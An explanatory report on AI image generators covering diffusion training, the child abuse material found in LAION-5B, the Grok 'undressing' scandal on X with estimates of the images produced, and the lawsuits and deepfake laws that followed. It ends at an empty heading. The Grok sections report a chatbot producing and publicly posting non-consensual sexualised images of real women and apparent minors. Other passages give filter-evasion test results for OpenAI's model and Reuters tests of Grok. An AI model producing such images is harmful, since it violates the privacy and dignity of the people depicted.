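# AI image generators, deepfakes and artists: the main disputes, case by case

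## How image generators work and where their pictures come from

An image generator is a program that follows a written instruction to create a new picture or alter one the user supplies. Programs that make realistic pictures reached the general public in 2022. Since then, people have complained about appearing in pictures of things that never happened, and artists and photographers have objected that companies used their work without asking to build these programs and now sell a substitute for it.

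The first complaint is about deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings, made or altered with AI, that show real people doing or saying things they did not. The second is about training data, the images and captions from which a generator learns. How a generator learns helps show why the two complaints are closely connected.

### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Noise is random variation in the pixels, like the static on an old television. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this approach could produce high-quality pictures. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey, still explains the method with the same formulas.

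Training begins with a real image. The program mixes noise into it:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, written as a long list of pixel values between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a list of the same length that holds random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000. $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1, shrinks as $t$ grows, and sets the proportions of the mixture. The noisy image is $x_t$. With the settings that Ho and colleagues chose, the original image enters the mixture at almost full strength at step 1. By step 500 its multiplier has dropped to about 0.28, against 0.96 for the noise, and by step 1,000 it is about 0.006, so the result is almost entirely noise.

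The model itself is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It receives the noisy image and the step number and returns a guess at the noise. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\;\lVert\, \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \,\rVert^2\;\right]$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ is the network's prediction of the noise, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over all the pixels, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over randomly chosen images, steps and noise. In each round of training, the training program picks an image and a step, adds noise, compares the prediction with the noise it added, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

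Ho and colleagues began with a more complicated loss that weighted each step separately. When they dropped the weighting, the pictures got much better. On a standard set of small images, their score for the statistical distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. They attribute this to the simple loss putting less emphasis on images with hardly any noise and more on the difficult, heavily noised ones. This also suggests why predicting noise teaches a network about pictures. To separate the noise from a partly obscured dog, the network must encode what dogs tend to look like.

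To make a new picture, the program starts at step 1,000 with pure static. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a small part of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats the process down to step 1. Different starting static gives a different picture. The program uses only the network's weights during this process, not a library of training images, but models do sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation.

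Ho and colleagues' model took no instructions. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the basis of the generator Stable Diffusion, was among the papers that added text. It ran the noising and denoising on a compressed version of each image, which saved a great deal of computing, and it added "cross-attention" layers, the parts of the network through which words can influence each region of the picture. During training, the network receives the caption along with the noisy image and uses both to predict the noise. When someone enters a prompt such as "a dog in the snow", it takes the caption's place, and each denoising step moves the static a little closer to pictures with similar captions.

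A person's name works as a prompt for the same reason. If an illustrator's name appears next to her paintings on web pages, or an actor's name next to his face, the network can learn the association.

### Starting from a photograph

A generator can also start from an existing picture. In inpainting, the user marks a region of a photograph and the program regenerates only that region, fitting it to the light and perspective around it. Another method adds noise to the whole photograph but stops partway. Around step 500, the detail is gone but the broad layout survives, and the program then removes the noise under a new instruction. Many recent generators accept a photograph along with text, so the user can describe the change in a sentence.

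The person in the photograph usually stays recognisable, which is what most users want. This also makes nudifiers possible, which are tools that turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude one.

A model can also acquire a face or a style that it handled poorly before. The technique is fine-tuning: someone resumes training, with the same kind of loss, on a small set of new pictures that share a label. The pictures might all show one person, or all come from one illustrator's portfolio. Since the weights already encode faces and brushwork in general, a small set can be enough. This once took real expertise. By January 2024, according to Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, one-click tools had put it within reach of anyone with a laptop. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

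### LAION-5B

Image generators are trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures. The best-documented collection is LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team compiled it. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the images that had alt-text, the short description a web page includes for screen readers. About 300 rented machines downloaded the pictures. The team discarded items with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, to remove poor matches. This last filter cut 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion, about 2.32 billion of which have English captions.

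What LAION published was a list of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants to train a model on it downloads the pictures themselves.

The CLIP filter tested whether the words matched the image, but no step tested whether the photographer or painter, or the person in the picture, had agreed to its use. The team ran detectors for pornography and watermarks, but it attached the scores as tags and left most flagged items in so that researchers could study them. It also recommended the dataset for academic research only. By then the makers of Stable Diffusion had already trained on three subsets, one of which consisted of images a program had rated as visually appealing.

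LAION was unusual in publishing its list, but not in scraping. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a training set of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It notes that a model that reproduces a training image verbatim raises questions of copyright, and also of privacy if the image is someone's photograph. A scraper that collects every captioned image gathers both artists' work and personal photographs, so the same dataset can lead to both complaints.

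In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B also contained links to known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. The researchers relied mainly on software that computes a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with databases of known abuse images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They did not look at the images themselves, and they passed the matches to child-protection organisations. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008.

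LAION took the dataset down at once and spent eight months working on it with child-protection groups. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). It had checked the old list against some 16 million fingerprints and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. LAION calls that figure an upper bound and says it refutes claims of "many thousands". This seems too strong, because fingerprints find only images that someone has already reported, and Thiel's methods had also found new candidates that outside parties then verified. The figure is an upper limit only on known material, and nobody has a good count of the rest. LAION also complains that it heard of the findings from the press one day before publication, which seems fairer.

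The few thousand abusive images were a tiny fraction of the list's 5.85 billion entries. The Marshall Independent's *Study shows AI image-generators being trained on explicit photos of children* (2023) reports that, before they were found, researchers had believed generators produced abusive images only by combining things they had learned separately. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, does not reject that view. It says the presence of the images need not have changed the output drastically but "likely does still exert influence", especially where repeated copies of one image reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. If generators produce abusive images mainly by combining what they learned separately, removing the images from the list was necessary but leaves that ability largely intact.

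### Two releases in 2022

The companies that trained on such data made very different choices about who could use their models. OpenAI began showing DALL·E 2 to a small group in April 2022. It was a hosted model, meaning it stayed on OpenAI's own servers, so the company received every request and could refuse it.

OpenAI removed the most explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data and restricted the use of faces. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the company rejected uploads containing realistic faces and blocked attempts to create the likeness of public figures. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that the company had also asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures containing faces, because of worries about bias. In June OpenAI let users share realistic faces of people who do not exist, and in September it dropped the ban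 on uploading real ones. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) quotes the company's reasons: new tools to detect misuse, film-makers who wanted to edit scenes, and a reconstructive surgeon who had used the program to help patients picture their results.

The surgeon's case is a good example of dual use, a term for any capability that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Any program that can convincingly alter a patient's face can also alter a stranger's.

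On 22 August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, meaning that the maker publishes the learned numbers and anyone can run or alter the model without the maker's controls. "They released the whole thing," wrote the programmer Willison (2022) in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. The model ran on a good home graphics card. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says that the licence makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, and that the package includes a safety filter whose settings "can be readily adjusted". The model did not have DALL·E 2's block on public figures. Within weeks the press reported that users had made fake nude pictures of celebrities with a leaked copy.

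The important difference is that OpenAI could change its rules for everyone at once. It tightened and relaxed its rules on faces several times in six months. Nobody can do that with weights that people have already downloaded. In August 2024, Runway ML took an older version of Stable Diffusion off the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That was eight months after the Stanford researchers had named it the most popular model for explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel had asked for such withdrawals, but they only stop new downloads from that site, and copies on private machines still work.

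Openness still had a benefit. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had put it on the web, whereas no outsider could examine DALL·E 2's training set. LAION relies heavily on this argument, and it is a good one, but it only supports publishing the data, which a company could do without releasing its model's weights.

### Late 2026

AI-generated pictures from 2022 often had mangled hands or gibberish lettering that gave them away. By late 2026 the best generators rarely make such mistakes, and their pictures can pass for photographs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools, and promises more natural light and texture and more recognisable subjects in edited photographs. Kling AI, a Chinese developer, followed in November with Kling Image 4.0. Its press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Kling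 AI Launches Kling Image 4.0 with Photographic Realism* (2026), claims 8K pictures that look straight from the camera and group portraits in which people no longer all have the same face. These are the sellers' own claims, but some testing supports the general point. Rebules's *Best AI Image Models 2026* (2026) reports that thirteen production professionals ranked OpenAI's GPT Image 2, already a generation old, above real photographs overall, though it had no statistically clear lead in direct comparisons. Everypixel, which ran the test, sells image generation, and the professionals were judging which picture was better rather than trying to spot the fake.

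OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) warns that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual and political ones. OpenAI therefore checks the written request, then any uploaded picture, then the finished image before the user sees it. It tested these checks with prompts designed to break its rules on violence, sex and other subjects. In the standard mode, the model made 3,112 images, an automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations, and the checks caught 658. In a slower mode that reasons before it draws, violations were much rarer, at 464 in 6,944 images, but the checks missed 58 of them. Ordinary users do not write prompts like these, so the figures are a poor guide to how many bad pictures get through in practice. They do show that some prohibited images get past a hosted model's controls when people try to break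 its rules. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can remove the controls altogether.

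## Grok and the undressed photographs on X

The checks on a hosted model are only as strict as its owner wants them to be. OpenAI's filters missed some forbidden pictures when testers tried to get around them. In the winter of 2025–26, users needed little effort to get such pictures from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own account on X, the social network that xAI also owns, and anyone there can write to it publicly. Large numbers of people asked it to strip women in other users' photos down to bikinis or less, and the account posted the results as public replies.

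### From "spicy mode" to the edit button

xAI released Grok in 2023, and Musk marketed it as more fun and irreverent than its rivals, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, traces the trouble back to Grok Imagine, the image generator that xAI launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult material. The mode arrived in August and allowed full nudity on Grok's own website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit.

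By April 2025 at the latest, people using X's phone app could press and hold a picture in anyone's post and tell Grok to change it, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025). In late December X added a visible button for this to its website, and it worked on pictures posted by anyone. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes people looking for ways around it. Some suggested uploading pictures as GIFs, which did not show the button but made the pictures look worse.

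Grok had been able to undress people in photographs for at least eight months when X introduced that button, and people could already ask for it by typing a request to Grok under someone else's post. AI Forensics describes requests such as "put her in a bikini" climbing throughout December. Some news reports still date the scandal from the button. Fatimah (2026), for instance, reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that complaints poured in after X introduced it. The button probably showed many people what Grok could do.

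### Nine days

On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. A few days later the account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Reporters quoted such posts, but the chatbot generates them in response to users' prompts, so they are poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or was fixing.

On 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before those posts. In the next nine days, from 31 December to 8 January, the account published more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. Musk was not the only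 cause, since requests were already rising and the web button was new, but the timing strongly suggests that his posts contributed.

A 23-year-old pre-medical student who gave her name only as Maddie told Bloomberg that she woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her with her boyfriend in a bar. One had told Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini. The other had told it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the pictures to X and heard nothing. When she reported a different post by one of the two strangers, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

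Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, said that some users treated her pictures as permission for things she had never agreed to. She wrote a post refusing consent and blocked Grok, but neither made a difference. She said she could not leave X because her work depends on it.

### The paywall and the January restrictions

On 9 January X limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. (Conger and colleagues give 8 January, possibly because of time zones.) The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still ask for the same things, and Futurism (2026) noted that the web version of Grok still made far more graphic pictures for free. AI Forensics found that verified users had requested 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and argued that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it.

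Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it the next day (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). On 14 January California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the same day X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reported that this also applied to paying subscribers. According to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, xAI also promised to "geoblock" content, meaning it would refuse it to users in places where it is illegal.

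The promise on editing covered only "the Grok account", meaning the chatbot's presence on X, and not the separate Grok app and website, where users get their pictures in private.

On X itself, the restrictions seem to have worked reasonably well. About half of Grok's images around the turn of the year showed people in very little clothing, but AI Forensics found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. This was before or on the day of the announcement, so xAI may already have switched on some filters. The paywall had also changed who was requesting images. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still dress women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

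Tests of the chatbot outside the public account went much worse. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters gave it photos of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures were meant to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43.

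The success rate dropped from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests this could easily be chance, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. Its other failures included error messages, no response and pictures of somebody else, so the failure rate overstates how often a safeguard blocked a request. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the tests don't cover those. They ran the same or nearly the same prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time.

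According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter at The Verge gave Grok photos of himself, and it removed his clothes for free in its app, on its website and in the chat window on X. If the filters did treat men and women differently, as the article suggests, xAI may have designed them around the complaints it had received rather than around consent.

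### Four counts of the images

The headline figures come from four separate counts, which measured different things.

The first was *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study by AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of 8,500 users. A Google Gemini model then assessed whether each image showed a person, how old they looked, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. A check of 100 images by hand gave similar proportions. Gemini judged that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and among these Bouchaud identified, by eye, 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. The study does not claim to be exhaustive, and it gives no total for X as a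 whole.

The figure of 6,700 an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes. It is her approximate count of the "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg's article does not explain how she judged them. It reports that the five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. The two figures are not quite comparable, because those sites specialise in undressing people, while Oh's count for Grok included images that were only suggestive.

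For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, to get the total of 4.4 million images. They ran 525,000 of these, all from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. By what they called a conservative estimate, at least 41% were sexualised images of women. They applied that share to the total to get 1.8 million.

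The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the largest estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or if it showed sexual fluids (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of them probably of children (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Scaling up to a total of 4.6 million images, CCDH estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 probably of children.

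| Who counted | Images and dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
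| CCDH, in Engadget | 20,000 images at random, 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear | 65%, or 3 million in eleven days |

The two totals for all images nearly agree. CCDH's period starts two days earlier, but those days added only about 35,000 images each if they were typical of the period before Musk's posts. Most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million therefore comes from the definitions. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and it counted swimwear as sexualised whatever the pose. It would have included a holiday picture in a bikini, which the newspaper might have left out.

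Averaged over the periods they cover, the newspaper's estimate comes to about 8,300 sexualised images an hour and CCDH's to about 11,400. Oh's 6,700 is the lowest of the three, though of the same order. She also calculated that 85% of all Grok's images were sexualised, a far higher share than anyone else found. Together, her two figures would mean that Grok posted only about 7,900 images an hour, compared with about 20,000 in the newspaper's estimate. Either Grok posted unusually few images on 5 January or she saw only part of the output, so the two larger studies seem safer to rely on for the proportion.

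The figure of 23,000 for children is the least certain, because it is an estimate from only 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and it is also uncertain whether the people shown were all under 18. Bouchaud found only 30 in a sample of the same size, but that study covered a slightly earlier period and counted only minimal attire, so the two results do not contradict each other.

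None of the four counts measured consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its 3 million includes pictures that people requested of themselves and pictures of people who do not exist. Bouchaud came closest, finding that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok were to someone else's post. But that figure covers every kind of request, including questions, and Bouchaud found only that at least a quarter of mentions asked for an image. Most of the undressing was probably unwanted, judging by the prompts and the victims' responses, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

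Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Anyone who distrusts CCDH because of this dispute can use the newspaper's figure of 1.8 million images of women in nine days, which is based on a stricter test.

### Who is responsible for the picture

Musk responded on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. TechSpot (2026) quotes an X spokesperson repeating this almost word for word and adding that the company removes illegal material, suspends accounts and works with the police. According to AI Forensics, the company's terms of service also make users responsible for what Grok produces for them. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, also said that users were responsible, which Hendrix and Jahangir note put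 him at odds with government colleagues.

The argument that users are responsible has some merit. The person who types the request knows whose photo it is and chooses to humiliate them, and Grok produces such a picture only when someone asks. The same editing tool also has harmless uses, such as removing a stranger from a wedding photo. Criminal law also usually targets users.

In July 2026 xAI filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). In August it sued an Arkansas photographer accused of turning photographs of his under-age clients into explicit images, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem,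 Sues a User* (2026) points out that Musk himself had joined in the bikini trend and promoted it.

AI Forensics argued that users could get the undressed pictures with plain requests, without tricking the system, so xAI could not say it had failed to foresee them. With most chatbots, a picture becomes public only if the user publishes it, but xAI had chosen to put its generator inside a social network, where Grok's account posted the pictures publicly by default.

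In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that Grok is "actually generating and creating the image". If judges accept that, xAI loses this defence, which social networks have relied on for decades.

Makers have a fair complaint about where such a duty would stop. AI Forensics itself concedes that no company can eliminate every harmful output, and a rule that punished each failure would also penalize careful companies. But Grok should be judged against what other companies managed at the time. Three rival chatbots declined the same or nearly the same requests that Grok accepted, so the precautions were available and evidently not very burdensome.

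Blaming users also leaves gaps. In Britain it was already a crime in January to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February, according to the media regulator Ofcom (2026). Someone who prompted Grok in January therefore did not commit the newer offence, and Grok's own account posted the picture. xAI's argument works only if punishing users excuses the company, but both can be liable for the same image.

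### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it and remove it quickly once they know about it. Its priorities include intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. The act applies to X because users share pictures with each other there, but it mostly does not apply to the standalone Grok, and in February Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images that people made there. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate inquiry into X and xAI. That inquiry covers both the development and the deployment of Grok.

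*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts without an age check could still reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to Grok. After X fixed this, Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties on children's access to harmful content, without ruling on whether X had breached them. It is still investigating X over illegal content, which includes the undressed photographs, so the narrowing should not much help X on the main charge. As of that update, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding but promised more news before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to have a site blocked.

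The EU's case falls under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The European Commission announced it on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), having already ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of building Grok into the network, and whether X sent it a risk report on Grok before doing so. The second question should be much easier to answer, since it only requires checking whether the report exists. AI Forensics noted that X's published risk assessments mention generative AI as a danger without naming Grok. It also warned that Grok's own app and website fell outside this law, the same gap that Ofcom had found in Britain.

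The Paris prosecutors' office confirmed on 2 January that it would investigate sexual deepfakes made with Grok, after complaints from two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel. The office widened an earlier investigation into X to include them, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Prosecutors have to determine whether someone committed a criminal offence, while Ofcom and the Commission are examining whether a company ran its service with enough care. AI Forensics did not judge whether there was an offence, but it sent French regulators examples from some two thousand Grok conversations, including pictures of people it suspected were minors.

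Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. She alleges that Grok generated explicit images of her, including one that showed her as a minor, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). She had earlier told the Guardian that Musk's supporters were using Grok to create a kind of revenge porn. Her suit seeks to hold xAI responsible for images that other people requested, and xAI denies that it is responsible for them.

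Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, filed a claim for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law at the High Court in London on 3 June. In January, after she criticised deepfake pornography, users had Grok generate pictures of her in a bikini. She also cites a video that she says showed her being drugged in preparation for a sexual assault. The data protection claim looks easier to argue, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data and Grok had to process it. The privacy claim raises the odd question of whether an image can misuse private information when the body in it is invented and reveals no real fact about hers.

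Asato wants damages and a precedent that companies are liable for how they design their AI systems. She compares xAI to a carmaker whose recall of a faulty car does nothing for the people already hurt. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she also asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that would stop Grok making such images of her. Such an order would go further than damages, because xAI would have to change the product itself.

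The plaintiff in a proposed class action in California alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, xAI would be deliberately adding abusive images to training data, whereas LAION included them because it failed to check its links.

The newest suits came on 23 November 2026, when the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026; Outlook India, *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*, 2026). They allege that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, and that those choices led to the spread of abusive images on the companies' platforms (AsiaOne, *States sue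 Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*, 2026). Because the states object to the design itself, including the spicy mode and the missing filters, they can argue their case without first deciding which user was to blame for which picture. Minnesota has gone further and banned nudifying tools outright, and xAI is challenging that law.

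## Three laws against sexual deepfakes

Three recent laws against sexual deepfakes apply to different people and companies. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish the images and requires platforms to remove them. Minnesota's ban on nudifying tools targets the companies that offer them. The European Union added a ban to its AI Act that falls mainly on companies whose image generators lack adequate safeguards.

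A hypothetical case shows how differently the three laws work. A university student saves a photo of a 20-year-old classmate from her social media page. He uploads it to a general-purpose image editor and asks for a nude version. The editor produces a realistic one, and he posts it on a large social network with her name.

| | Take It Down Act | Minnesota's ban | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The student, and the network if it ignores her request | The company behind the editor | The company behind the editor, if its safeguards were inadequate |
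| What the classmate can demand | Removal within 48 hours, and restitution if a court convicts him | Damages and a court order against the company | Nothing under the ban itself, though she can use other laws |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison for the student, civil penalties for the network | $500,000 for each use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| State in December 2026 | Fully in force | On hold during xAI's appeal | In force, with guidelines still in draft |

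### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to "knowingly publish" a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent to publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it, including psychological or reputational harm.

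The student would probably be guilty even if he meant the post as a joke, because actual harm is enough. If he were convicted, the court would also have to order him to pay the classmate restitution. If she were under 18, the maximum sentence would be three years, and the most explicit pictures would fall under older and harsher laws on child abuse material. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime. But if he made the picture and kept it on his phone without threatening anyone, he would not have broken this law.

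The second half of the Act concerns platforms. The classmate can send the network a signed request that identifies the picture, gives her contact details and states her good-faith belief that she did not consent to it. The network then has 48 hours to remove the picture, and must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. A cropped or recoloured version is not identical, so she may have to report it separately. The network does not have to look for non-consensual pictures before somebody complains.

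Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The Act covers websites and apps that mainly carry users' own material, and the National Law Review (2026) lists messaging tools and video games among the places where such pictures spread. The Act does not cover e-mail or internet access providers. An editor that returns a picture privately to one user is not mainly a forum for users' material, so the company behind it would probably have no duty to the classmate under the Act. The Act gives victims no right to sue, so if the network misses the deadline, she can only complain to the FTC.

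Critics worry about wrongful removals, and the Act makes them likely. A platform that leaves a picture up risks FTC penalties, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from liability if the facts made it look unlawful. A cautious company with two days to decide will therefore delete. Someone could exploit this to remove a news photograph, or a consensual picture that a performer sells for a living. US copyright law has a similar system for pirated material, but it lets uploaders contest removals and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. Congress put neither protection into the Take It Down Act.

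Supporters can point out that only the person in the picture or someone she has authorised can request removal, which rules out most strangers, and that the FTC can act only when a platform fails to "reasonably comply". They are also right that removal must be fast, because a fake nude does much of its damage in the first few days and a platform that waited to hear both sides would often act too late. But Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and added a right to contest removals afterwards, with very little harm to victims.

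### Minnesota's ban

In June 2024 Molly Kelley, a Minnesota woman, learned that a close family friend had used photographs from her social media to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to 80 women in the state, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). Kelley and two other victims campaigned for a law against the tools he had used. The state Senate passed it 65 to 0 and the House 132 to 1.

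The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or nudifying pictures for them. The law defines nudifying as altering or generating a picture of an identifiable person to show an intimate part that the original does not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person pictured. The law also forbids advertising such a service.

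The classmate could sue the company behind the editor for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees, and ask the court to order it to stop. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The student would not be liable under this law because he neither owned nor controlled the editor. The network would not be liable either if it only showed his post. The law also leaves Section 230 intact.

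The company would also have no obvious way to defend itself by showing that it had taken care. OpenAI's checks, for instance, missed some forbidden pictures in testing. If one had been a fake nude of a real person, OpenAI could have faced the full penalty in Minnesota, however good its filters were. It might argue that a company does not "allow" what it tries to block, which is a sensible reading, but the law does not define the word.

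The legislators made an exception for services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgment by a human creator. This protects ordinary photo-editing software, in which a user could paint a nude by hand, but not an editor that makes one from a single typed sentence.

### xAI's lawsuit

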